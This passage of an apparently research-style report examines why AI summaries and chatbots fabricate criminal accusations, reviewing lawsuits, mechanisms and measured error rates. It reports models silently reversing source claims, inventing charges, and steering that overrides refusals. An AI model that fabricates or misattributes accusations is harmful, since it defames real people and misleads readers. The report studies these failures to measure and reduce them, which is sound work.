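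Even people who find out about an accusation have reasons not to sue. A lawsuit costs money and repeats the accusation in public, and someone who can't show damages may lose, as Walters did. Public figures may find it easier to attract lawyers and attention, but American law makes it harder for them to win. Some people may have agreed to arbitration, as Battle did, and their disputes may leave little public record.

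The suits are also an unusual sample of the errors. Grybniak filed two of the nine, and Starbuck had sued Meta over a false chatbot statement before he sued Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Another plaintiff, Wolf River Electric, is a solar company rather than a person. If Google is right that Starbuck provoked the chatbots, some of the suits may concern answers that ordinary users would seldom see.

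For the same reasons, the cases can't show which kind of error is most common or which company's system is worst. Google appears in many of them, but that may only reflect how many people use its search engine. Bernklau's case became public without a defamation suit, so a count of American lawsuits would miss it. To estimate how often summaries contain false accusations, researchers would have to sample summaries before anyone complains about them.

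## Why models produce these claims

Court filings record what a chatbot or search overview wrote, but not what happened inside the model to produce it. Researchers have studied the causes of unsupported claims mostly with harmless facts, such as those about capital cities and basketball players. The case for counting false accusations the same as other unsupported claims is stronger if both have the same causes.

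The experiments mostly point to faults that occur in summaries of both crime stories and other news. They also give some reason to expect these faults more often with crime stories, though none measured the difference.

### Training summaries that add facts

Early neural summarizers learned from articles paired with human-written summaries. One widely used collection, XSum, contains 226,711 BBC articles, each split so that the opening sentence serves as the summary and the rest as the source. Opening sentences often contain details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so the "correct" summary can include facts missing from the source.

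Maynez and colleagues checked 500 of these pairs with three annotators each. In 76.9% of the journalists' own sentences, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported.

Training teaches a model to do the same. The model assigns a probability to each word of the human summary, given the source and the words so far, and training raises those probabilities by minimizing

−Σ log p(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁),

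where *x* is the source and *yₜ* is word number *t* of the summary. The formula doesn't check whether the source supports *yₜ*. If the journalist wrote "Paul Marsh, 46" and the source has only "Mr Marsh", training rewards a model for guessing the first name and the age.

In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), Nan, Nallapati and colleagues tested whether models invent names because they are trained on summaries that name things absent from the source. They removed every pair with such a summary from the XSum training set, about a third of the total, and trained BART on the rest. The share of names in BART's summaries that also occurred in the source rose from 93.6% to 98.2%. Cao and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and found that BART produced fewer factual names and other entities as the share of noisy summaries grew.

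The size of the effect is less certain. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) reports that similar cleaning lowered the hallucination rate by 26.8% on CNN articles but by only 3.3% on XSum. The problem also occurs outside the BBC's English articles. *mFACE* (2022) used an automatic entailment test on news summaries in 45 languages, and in all but three languages, fewer than half of the training summaries passed.

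Models also make errors that are rare in their training data, so bad training summaries can't be the whole explanation. Maynez and colleagues found that 7.4% of the journalists' sentences misused material from the article, compared with 16.9% to 19.9% of the summaries from the four models they tested. Those models are old, and the percentages may not apply to today's chatbots, which have much broader training.

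This mechanism could explain an invented name or charge, since crime reports often open with those details. But the filtering experiments counted all names alike and did not examine accusations separately.

### What a model remembers about a name

A model can answer from facts it learned during training instead of from the source. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by taking passages from which a model had answered a question correctly and replacing the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

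They measured this tendency with a memorization ratio,

*M* = *pₒ* / (*pₒ* + *pₛ*),

where *pₒ* is how often the model gives the original answer and *pₛ* is how often it gives the substitute. On questions from the training set, or with answers that occurred there, *M* rose from under 15% in the smallest model they tested to at least 50% in the largest. Retraining on altered passages nearly removed the problem, cutting *M* from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions.

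On familiar questions, the model was also less likely to use the new name in the passage when it belonged to an obscure person. Sometimes it gave neither the old name nor the new one. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such answers and classed 47.5% as hallucinations, so a conflict between memory and source can produce an answer that comes from neither.

Newer models still show the conflict, but its strength depends heavily on the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models short false statements, such as "The capital of Poland is London", each followed by a question about the same fact. Across six types of fact, the models gave the remembered answer 24% of the time on average, and larger models tended to do so more often. When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (word pieces) supported the false statement, every model became more likely to follow the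 text. This is reassuring for summaries, because most source documents are longer and more coherent than the short prompts.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses the quality of the evidence to reconcile studies that seem to disagree. In one study it cites, models followed fluent contrary passages 96% of the time. Following the text can be a mistake when a task calls for stored knowledge. On such tasks, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

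A model's memory of a topic can also affect how it reads a document, even when its wrong answer doesn't come from that memory. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2026) tested nine models on 100 Wikipedia excerpts about famous topics, with the names, dates and numbers replaced by invented ones. The questions required the same reasoning as those about the original excerpts. When the correct answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine models did worse on the reasoning questions, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers repeated the fact from the original article.

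In this test, recent models seldom replaced what a source said with a remembered fact, but they read less accurately when the content was unfamiliar. Most people in crime reports are unfamiliar to models, so a model may confuse them more easily than it would confuse two presidents. This is an inference, because the benchmark replaced dates and numbers as well as names and had no questions about who committed a crime.

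A model can add details from its training data to a summary. *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control* (Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) gives an older example, involving an article in which a football captain, referred to only as Anderson, alleged that an opponent had punched him. BART's summary called the captain Gary Anderson, although his first name was Steven, and also gave the accused player a wrong first name. When the researchers hid the word before "Anderson" and had BART fill the gap, it suggested the first names of better-known sportsmen. They think the real names were too rare in BART's training data.

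This case is close to identity conflation. The summary kept the word "alleged" but attached a real allegation to the wrong full name.

*Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) gives the other example, in which PEGASUS, an older summarization model, named a CNN correspondent who wasn't in the source. The paper suggests that the correspondent's name had appeared with the topic, Yemen, in other news articles. The same kind of association could lead a model to put a crime reporter into a crime story, as may have happened to Martin Bernklau, but one summary isn't enough to establish the cause.

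### How memory and evidence could add up

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a remembered association might combine with a source.

Suppose the source reports that police arrested Paul Marsh, and a model is choosing between "arrested" and the false word "convicted". If *p* is the probability of "convicted", its log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Zero means an even chance, and a negative number means that "arrested" is more likely. Assume that three influences simply add:

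log-odds of "convicted" = *s* + *m* + *q*.

Here *s* is the evidence from the source, *m* is the learned association between the name Paul Marsh and a conviction, which could come from a better-known namesake, and *q* is the effect of a query such as "Paul Marsh conviction". Let *m* be 3 and *q* be 1.5. Let *s* be −8 for a source that plainly states that no trial has taken place, and −4 for one that only mentions the arrest.

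| Influences included | Probability of "convicted", clear source | Probability of "convicted", brief source |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| Source and remembered link | 0.7% | 27% |
| Source, remembered link and query | 2.9% | 62% |

The remembered link multiplies the odds of the false word by about 20 (e³) in both columns. The false word remains unlikely with the clear source, but with the brief one, the query makes it more likely than the true word, even though the model would have produced it less than 2% of the time from the source alone.

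A model like this would rarely make the error, because it has not learned to associate most names with a crime. It could still be wrong more often than right about a few people, and those errors would barely change its average error rate over thousands of articles.

Real models may not combine influences by simple addition. Fouilhé and colleagues compared the log-probability of the remembered answer with that of the answer in the text. The difference is a log-odds if no other answer is possible. But they measured it for facts such as capitals and company founders, so the values of *m* and *q* for a name and a crime are unknown.

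### Keeping each person with the right deed

A summary of the Harbour Fund story has to link the theft to Marsh and the report of the missing money to Cole. Researchers call this linking "binding". A model can copy every name and action correctly and still link an action to the wrong person.

Maynez and colleagues give a harmless example from an article about the 2016 London mayoral election. The article named Boris Johnson as mayor and Sadiq Khan as the likely Labour candidate. One model's summary called Khan the former mayor. Both the name and the office appeared in the article, but the office was Johnson's.

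Forcing a model to use names from the source can make it misuse source material more often. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier correction method that replaces each name missing from the source with a name of the same type from the source. Annotators checked 50 summaries. The share that added material absent from the source fell from 54% to 48%, but the share that misused material from the source rose from 39% to 57%.

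In the Harbour Fund case, such a correction might replace the invented thief, Ian Reed, with Dana Cole. The new sentence would be just as false, and readers who know that Cole works on the fund's accounts might find it easier to believe. This result is the best evidence here on role errors, because a change to the system increased the number of wrong connections. But it comes from a small sample and an old model, and the annotators didn't count accusations.

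### Names that switch off "I don't know"

Chatbots often decline to answer when they lack the facts, and researchers who study the internal workings of models have found part of the mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. In Google's Gemma 2 models, one feature was active mostly on names the model could recall facts about, and another mostly on names it could not. Both features showed this pattern for basketball players, films, songs and cities.

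The researchers tested whether these features affect the answers by changing their strength while asking the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented an answer to a question about a made-up basketball player that it had declined before the change.

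Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that makes the model decline to answer is on by default, and features for a familiar name turn it off. The model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it consistently stated that Batkin played chess.

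The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. If a name is familiar but the model has no other facts about that person, the familiarity may turn off the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible answer. The people most at risk may therefore be those with slightly familiar names, such as a local politician or a journalist with many bylines, rather than the famous or the unknown.

It is less clear whether this causes fabricated accusations. The experiments tested models on harmless facts recalled from memory, with no source to summarize. ChatGPT's reversal in the Walters case resembles a refusal being overridden, but nobody has published a trace of that model's internal activity. Familiarity with Walters's name also can't explain how the accusation began, because ChatGPT invented the crime before naming him.

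Another finding from Anthropic may help explain why a model continues an accusation once it has started. In a test with a harmful request, Claude stopped giving instructions only after it had finished a grammatical sentence, because features that promote grammar and consistency had kept the sentence going. Similarly, a summary that begins "Police charged" needs a person and an offence to complete the sentence. Applying this finding to accusations is speculative, since the test concerned refusals of dangerous requests.

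### Copying from the source and adding from memory

The experiments on familiar names do not show what happens when a model is given a source document. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examined this case in Llama models that answered from supplied documents. Some attention heads, which the paper calls copying heads, carry information from the documents into the answer, while feed-forward layers add knowledge that the model stored during training.

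Models tended to hallucinate when the attention heads that copy from the documents used them less and the later feed-forward layers, which supply stored knowledge, contributed more. The researchers reduced hallucinations by strengthening the copying and weakening the influence of stored knowledge. This fits cases where a summary contains an accusation that the retrieved page does not. It could also fit identity conflation, if stored facts about a famous person outweigh a page about someone else with the same name.

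A model does not divide neatly into parts that draw on the supplied text and parts that draw on memory. Fouilhé and colleagues cite earlier work in which "context heads" and "memory heads" switched roles after slight changes to the conflict between text and memory, so an adjustment that helps with one prompt may fail with another. Their own results are consistent with *ReDeEP* on the importance of later layers, because the remembered answer and the answer from the text separated clearly only in the second half of each network.

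None of this explains a role error such as "Dana Cole stole the money". The copying heads could carry over Cole, the theft and the money correctly, and the sentence would still be false because it gives Cole the wrong role.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Developers who choose models by these scores will favour models that guess.

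The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtracting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

The paper also explains why models struggle with facts about obscure people. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from general patterns, so it needs to have seen that fact in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the paper predicts that a model without further training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Criminal records are similarly arbitrary, because knowing someone's job and home town doesn't reveal whether they have a conviction.

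Henderson and colleagues offer a related explanation, which they did not test, for ChatGPT's false claim about Lemley. They argue that models tend to be accurate about people who appear often in the training data but can fall back on a "best guess" about others. Lemley has written academic articles on the area of law involved, which may have led the model to associate his name with the wrongdoing itself.

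The argument about guessing applies less directly to summaries than to exam questions. A summarizer doesn't have to say whether Marsh has a conviction, and can omit the subject without losing a point. Omitting it becomes a disadvantage when a user asks about convictions or a test penalizes evasive responses, as FACTS does. But FACTS also penalizes ungrounded claims, so it doesn't reward guessing the way a simple exam does.

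### Leading queries

Someone checking whether Paul Marsh can be trusted might search the web for "Paul Marsh scam". The word "scam" could influence the summary in two ways.

The wording of a search can change which pages the system retrieves. A search for "Paul Marsh" alone might find the Harbour Fund's website. Adding "scam" favours pages that contain both terms, including one where Marsh warns pensioners about a scam and one about a different Paul Marsh who ran a scam.

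The query can also change what the model writes about those pages. The user seems to expect a paragraph that connects Marsh with a scam, and "Marsh warned about a scam" is only a few words from "Marsh ran a scam". If the pages don't connect him with any wrongdoing, the accurate response is to say so, but that answers the query less directly.

Experiments make it plausible that a prompt's wording influences what a model writes. Fouilhé and colleagues kept a false statement about a capital fixed and changed only how they asked about it. In one model, Qwen3-14B, switching between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course" changed the rate of answers from memory by 95 percentage points. Anthropic gave Claude a hard maths problem with a hint about the answer, and the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that led to it.

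Henderson and colleagues warn that a model asked about allegations against a person can produce a false story with invented quotations and newspaper articles. Their warning concerns chatbots that answer from memory. In a search summary, the retrieved pages might make fabrication less likely, or they might supply details that make a false story more convincing.

The evidence on retrieval is more indirect. Longpre and colleagues trained models on passages from further down the search rankings and found that the less relevant passages made the models rely more on memory. This suggests that developers who train on poor search results may get models that ignore good ones. The study doesn't show how a single bad search affects a model that is already trained.

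Researchers could test the effect of a query's wording fairly simply by running the same names with and without "scam", first with a live search and then with the pages held fixed. Any difference that remained with fixed pages would come from the wording. None of the experiments here did this.

### From suspicion to fact

Attribution loss needs no invented name and no false memory, because the model only has to drop "police suspect" or "a neighbour claimed".

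*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested something similar with 1,090 rumour targets from six events on Twitter. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The study raises the concern that models accept a coherent explanation because it fits scattered true reports, even when those reports don't establish it.

This could easily happen with a crime. One page might report that money is missing, another that Marsh had access to the accounts, and a third that he has left town. All three reports could be true and Marsh could still be innocent. A model that combines them into "Marsh stole the money" has added an accusation that appears on none of the pages.

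Accepting a rumour as true is a different error from dropping its attribution. A model could classify a rumour as true and still write "police suspect" because the source uses those words. To show that the two errors are linked, researchers would have to check whether the models that accept the most rumours also drop the most attributions.

### Whether accusations have causes of their own

The table matches each mechanism to the accusations it could explain. In every row, the last column is an inference.

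| Mechanism | Accusation it could explain | What researchers tested | What remains inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training summaries that add facts | Invention | Names in news summaries, before and after cleaning the data | Models also learn to add charges |
| Memory that competes with the source | Identity conflation, invention | Answers about capitals, wars and similar facts | A remembered crime acts like a remembered capital |
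| Faulty binding | Role error | Misused material in news summaries | Models swap crimes as they swap other details |
| Familiar names that turn off refusals | Invention | Questions about athletes, films, songs and cities | The same features matter when a model has a source |
| Stored knowledge that outweighs copying | Invention, identity conflation | Llama answers based on supplied documents | The pattern holds for accusations |
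| Scoring that rewards guessing | Invention | Mathematical argument about tests | The incentive carries over to summaries |
| Leading queries | Role error, identity conflation, invention | Question wording and a hint in a maths problem | A word such as "scam" has a similar effect |
| Acceptance of rumours | Attribution loss | Rumours from Twitter | Models that accept a rumour also drop its attribution |

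The main argument that fabricated accusations are ordinary errors is that each of these mechanisms could equally give someone the wrong job or birthplace.

One experiment suggests that sensitive content can change how models summarize. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents from shared templates. In each pair, one document made a claim that agreed with what the paper calls the model's beliefs, and the other made a conflicting claim. Every model summarized the conflicting documents less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when the researchers simply asked for a summary.

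The changes were often severe on safety topics such as health misinformation and social bias. One version of the open model Tulu 3 silently reversed the source's claim in 46.9% of summaries, up from 6.2% before developers trained it on preferences between responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely reversed a claim on these topics and more often refused to summarize it.

Models may also distort a source depending on its subject, though this doesn't clearly produce accusations. In the experiment, models altered or withheld claims that were in the source. Some summaries weakened "confirmed" to "alleges", which would tend to protect an accused person. Reversing a claim without saying so could turn a report of someone's innocence into a report of guilt, though the experiment didn't include such a case. The effect nearly disappeared on subjects about which the models had no confident belief, and most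 private people are probably such subjects.

The evidence suggests that fabricated accusations come from ordinary faults, which have more opportunities to occur in crime stories than in, for example, a story about coffee drinkers. A crime report links suspects, victims, witnesses and officials to the same act. Many of their names are rare or shared with someone else. The central claim is often only a suspicion, and people search for these names because they want to know about wrongdoing.

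If this is right, improving overall accuracy should reduce false accusations, but not necessarily as fast as it reduces other errors. Cleaning training summaries could remove many invented names without fixing role errors, and replacing unsupported names could even add role errors. Developers would need to know which fault causes the accusations before assuming that better average accuracy protects the people in the source.

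Researchers could test this by adapting the paired documents that Zahraei et al. and Tighidet et al. already use. One version of a story would report that Paul Marsh is a suspect in a theft, and the other that he is a candidate for a prize. Everything else would stay the same, including the number of people and how familiar their names are. If models called the suspect a thief no more often than they called the candidate a winner, false accusations would have no special cause in that setting. A difference would show that the crime itself matters, and researchers could then vary the names and the query to help find out why.

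## How often it happens

Vectara's leaderboard, a study of news assistants by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), and the research papers closest to the subject all count errors, but none counts fabricated accusations per summary. Any estimate has to start from the rates of related errors, such as how often summaries drop an attribution, swap two people's roles or make an unsupported claim of any kind.

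The closest evidence comes from ReTold-2k, the dataset that Park and colleagues released with their study of six types of distortion.

### News articles retold as summaries and stories

Park and colleagues collected 2,000 English news articles from 2014 to 2026, spread over seven world regions and four levels of severity. The most severe quarter covered events such as terrorist attacks and massacres. The next covered killings and airstrikes, the third covered disasters and financial fraud, and the mildest covered diplomacy, trade and sports.

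Three smaller commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, each summarized every article at a little over half its length. One of the three also rewrote each article as a story of about 200 words, told by an assigned narrator such as a victim, a perpetrator or a neutral observer. The models declined 74 of the story requests, and 1,923 articles had both a summary and a story from the same model.

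The two models that had not written a text then compared it with the article. They checked for each type of distortion and decided whether it was excusable given the narrator's viewpoint. For example, a victim may leave out facts they couldn't have known, but no narrator may leave out the person who did the harm. No distortion was excusable in a summary, because a summary has no narrator.

The table shows the share of texts with each unexcused distortion. Each figure is the average across the three judge models, and the number after "±" is the standard deviation across judges.

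| Distortion | What changes | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim Laundering | A claim loses its attribution | 44.9% ± 24.5 | 34.0% ± 13.8 |
| Selective Omission | Substantive content disappears | 43.7% ± 18.1 | 32.9% ± 16.1 |
| Invented Addition | New facts or evaluations appear | 41.7% ± 31.7 | 54.6% ± 26.2 |
| Vanishing Actor | A harmful act loses the person who did it | 1.4% ± 1.3 | 8.3% ± 6.8 |
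| Causal Fading | A stated cause loses its link to the effect | 2.4% ± 1.3 | 16.9% ± 13.6 |
| Role Reversal | Perpetrator and victim change places | 0.0% | 1.2% ± 1.3 |

The paper calls the last three types accountability distortions, because they change who did what to whom. Both judges found such a distortion in 0.4% of summaries, or about eight of the 1,923, compared with 6.4% of stories. Role reversal did not occur in the summaries.

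The 0.4% rate is encouraging, but it measures role errors, not fabricated accusations. Vanishing Actor and Causal Fading errors usually remove blame from someone. Only Role Reversal blames the wrong person, and it might not cover a false accusation against Dana Cole, who is neither perpetrator nor victim.

An invented criminal charge would fall under Invented Addition, which the judges found in 41.7% of summaries. Most of these additions are presumably harmless, since the category includes any new fact or evaluative phrase. The paper doesn't report how many accuse someone.

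The 0.4% also depends on requiring two judges to agree. At least one judge found an accountability distortion in about 7% of summaries. By that looser count, the rate rose from 6.0% for the mildest news to 9.5% for the most severe. Violent news may therefore be somewhat harder to summarize accurately, although whether the task was to write a summary or a story mattered far more than the subject.

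### Lost attributions and shifted blame

Attribution loss was common, especially in summaries as compared with stories. The judges' strictness varied widely, but Park and colleagues also used a simple program that searched for attribution phrases without relying on a model's judgment. By that measure too, attributions were scarcer in the retellings.

A dropped attribution is often harmless, as when "the ministry said exports rose" becomes "exports rose". It matters when the claim is that a named person stole money. If losing the attribution turned an allegation into a statement of guilt in one of every hundred summaries that lost one, this alone would produce a fabricated accusation in 0.45% of all summaries, or about 1 in 220. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, but researchers could measure the real rate from the dataset, which includes 5,985 summaries and the judgments on them.

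When the models shifted blame in the stories, they more often made the perpetrator look less responsible. The judges could determine a direction for 813 detections involving the perpetrator, and 548 of these (67.4%) lightened the blame. The neutral observer was the most lenient narrator, with 35 detections that lightened the blame and two that increased it. The bereaved family member was the only narrator with more detections that increased the blame (44) than lightened it (30).

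These results suggest that a model left free to retell a crime does not generally make it sound worse. They provide little evidence about fabricated accusations in summaries, because they come only from stories and concern people whom the article already presented as perpetrators. In the other 265 detections, the story made such people look more responsible, which is a different error from accusing a bystander.

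The judges often disagreed about the cases that matter here. On accountability distortions, two judges disagreed 65.9% of the time when a perpetrator was implicated and 2.7% of the time otherwise. Part of that gap may come from the method, because judges recorded whom a distortion affected only after finding one. The cases with no perpetrator recorded therefore probably include many easy ones in which both judges found no distortion.

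People also had trouble agreeing when three of the paper's authors relabeled 50 disputed cases. In 32 of them, the models had disagreed about whether any distortion had occurred, and the three authors were unanimous on only 13. In the other 18, the dispute was over whether the narrator's viewpoint excused the change, and they were unanimous on two. That second question doesn't arise for summaries, but two studies that each use a single, different model to count false accusations could still get very different rates.

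### Forty answers for journalists

Hagar and colleagues tested a task closer to what a reporter might do with documents. They asked each tool five questions about the TikTok dispute, from a broad one about the arguments for a ban to a narrow one about particular court cases. They repeated the questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents, though ChatGPT accepted at most 100.

Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were overinterpretations rather than wrong names or numbers. For example, an answer would describe an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in the document indicated this, or present a quoted person's concern as the tool's own conclusion. The researchers conclude that reporters should check interpretation and attribution as carefully as facts.

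The findings on invention are only partly reassuring, because several of the hallucinations contained made-up quotations, which can accuse someone as easily as a made-up charge can. In one of the worst errors, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, a motive the cited document did not mention. In a story about a theft, an invented motive could make a suspect look guilty.

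Forty answers are too few for a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share with a hallucination could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The answers also covered only one subject, and one person labeled them all. The paper is also inconsistent about whether ChatGPT or Gemini supplied only ten answers, though its other totals fit ChatGPT better.

The sample is better evidence of the kinds of error than of how often they occur. In both the sample and ReTold-2k, models often dropped attributions, even though the two studies used different models, documents and methods. For someone accused in a news story, a summary that omits "police said" may therefore be a more common danger than one that invents a crime.

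### Questions about the news

The largest study of AI answers about the news, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), used journalists rather than models as judges. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had a significant problem and 31% had sourcing problems. A fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

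These percentages include errors that accuse nobody, so none of them comes close to measuring how often AI fabricates accusations. An answer that names a former prime minister as the current one has a major accuracy problem, and an answer with a missing link has a sourcing problem even if every sentence is true. The 20% figure is more relevant than the 45% figure, but it still combines outdated facts with invented ones.

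The study gives some evidence of improvement. The full report compares the BBC's results with those from a smaller first round, which the BBC ran itself and published in February 2025. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, according to the EBU. In the second round, about a third of the answers from Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity still had a significant problem, as did about half of Gemini's.

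A third round of the research doesn't seem to have followed by mid-2026. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television still used the October 2025 figures when it reported the EBU's call for stricter accountability from AI companies. Those figures describe the assistants as they were in 2025.

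### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara's test comes closest to measuring how well models summarize a document using only that document. Each model receives an article and must summarize it in at most a fifth of its length, using only what the article contains. Vectara's own detector then scores the summary between 0 and 1, and the company counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination.

When the company launched the current version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, even though it led the 2025 FACTS table. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. According to DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, the last update was in May 2026, so newer models have probably displaced some of these.

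The rates depend heavily on the test. They were much higher with Vectara's new articles than on its earlier leaderboard, which the company expected because the new articles are longer and harder. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B on a second Vectara leaderboard, which uses a different judge.

These numbers are at best a rough upper limit on how often summaries contain fabricated accusations. If the detector caught every unsupported claim, at most 3.3% of the best model's summaries could contain a fabricated accusation. The true share is almost certainly far lower, because an unsupported claim can be about anything, such as a date or the settings of an electronic device, and one of Vectara's sample articles is a technical manual.

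If a model declines to summarize an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the hallucination rate and reports a separate answer rate. This is sensible for a general leaderboard, but it could hide some of the risk of false accusations, because a model that often declined to summarize violent crime stories would face fewer of the articles in which it could falsely accuse someone. In ReTold-2k, Claude accounted for 72 of the 74 refusals to write a story, and a rough sorting of all the refusals attributed 42 to policy grounds.

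Vectara could get a first estimate of the accusation rate with fairly little work. If the detector flags 3.3% of summaries, about 7,700 articles would produce roughly 250 flagged summaries, and at 13.6% they would produce about 1,050. A few people could read those and count the accusations. They would miss any in summaries the detector had failed to flag, but they would learn how often a flagged summary contains an accusation.

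### The claim that 6% are "ethical violations"

Cossio writes that ethical violations, the category that includes ChatGPT's false accusations against a professor and a mayor, make up 6% of hallucinations "in some analyses". Multiplying 6% by a general error rate of 10% would seem to give six summaries with such violations in every thousand.

Cossio's number is unreliable. One of the three works cited for it is a survey of errors in computer code. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) sorts those errors into four main categories, including code that breaks the rules of the programming language and code that crashes when it runs. None concerns ethics or defamation.

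The same 6% figure had appeared three months earlier in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations* (Joshi, 2025), which divides hallucinations into factual contradictions (35%), contextual irrelevance (28%), logical inconsistencies (19%), temporal disorientation (12%) and ethical violations (6%). Cossio gives the same 19% and 12% for logic and time, and cites Joshi for the 19%, so the 6% may well have come from Joshi too.

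Joshi credits each of the five percentages to a different web article. One is an Amazon product announcement, and another is a developer's account of fixing an app. Yet the percentages add up to exactly 100%, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with figures from five unrelated articles. Either someone measured all five together or nobody measured them, and Joshi doesn't describe a sample of hallucinations they could have come from.

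The 6% figure would not measure how often AI summaries fabricate accusations, even if a real count supported it. Cossio's category includes bad financial information and invented legal rulings as well as defamation, and the two false accusations in it did not come from summaries. Until someone produces the original count, the figure is unsuitable for any estimate of fabricated accusations.

### Why large benchmarks can miss rare errors

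Suppose someone carefully checks *n* summaries and finds no fabricated accusations. The true rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may simply not have come up. If each summary independently has a probability *p* of containing one, the chance of finding none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

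*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to several sample sizes.

| Summaries checked, with no accusation found | Upper bound on the rate | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 1 in 13 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1 in 167 |
| 1,923 | 0.16% | 1 in 640 |
| 7,700 | 0.039% | 1 in 2,570 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1 in 33,000 |

The third row applies to the role reversals in ReTold-2k. Finding none in 1,923 summaries rules out only rates above about 1 in 640, and only if the judges would have noticed every case. The fourth row roughly matches the size of Vectara's test. Even if all 7,700 summaries were free of false accusations, which nobody has shown, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 2,570. At that rate, a search engine that wrote a million summaries a day would produce about 390 false accusations a day.

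The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because many articles give a model little opportunity to accuse anyone. If only 500 of the 7,700 articles reported a crime, the bound for crime stories would be 1 in 167. A detector that misses half of all false accusations would also double every bound in the table, so 7,700 apparently clean summaries would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,300.

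Comparing two models takes even more data. If one model makes a false accusation in 1 of every 1,000 summaries and another does so in 2, the second would harm twice as many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 23,500 summaries from each model, roughly three times Vectara's whole dataset.

Researchers can learn more from a smaller sample by choosing documents that offer many chances for error, such as crime reports with several named people. The resulting rate would apply only to documents like those. To estimate a rate for all summaries, they would also need to know how often people ask for summaries of such documents, which search companies are best placed to know.

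### Whether the general error rate predicts the accusation rate

The two rates are connected by a simple identity. If *e* is the share of summaries with any unsupported claim, and *s* is the share of those summaries in which at least one unsupported claim is a fabricated accusation, then the accusation rate is

*a* = *e* × *s*.

A leaderboard measures *e*. It predicts *a* only if *s* is about the same for every model and every use. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, *s* was zero for Model A, which only got dates wrong, and 20% for Model B, which falsely reported convictions in five of its 25 faulty summaries.

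Nobody has published *s* for any real model, so the evidence is indirect. Hagar and colleagues saw the same kinds of error in all three tools, although the share of faulty answers differed threefold. This supports a stable *s*, since we would expect the same pattern if better tools made fewer errors of every kind, but it rests on only 12 faulty answers.

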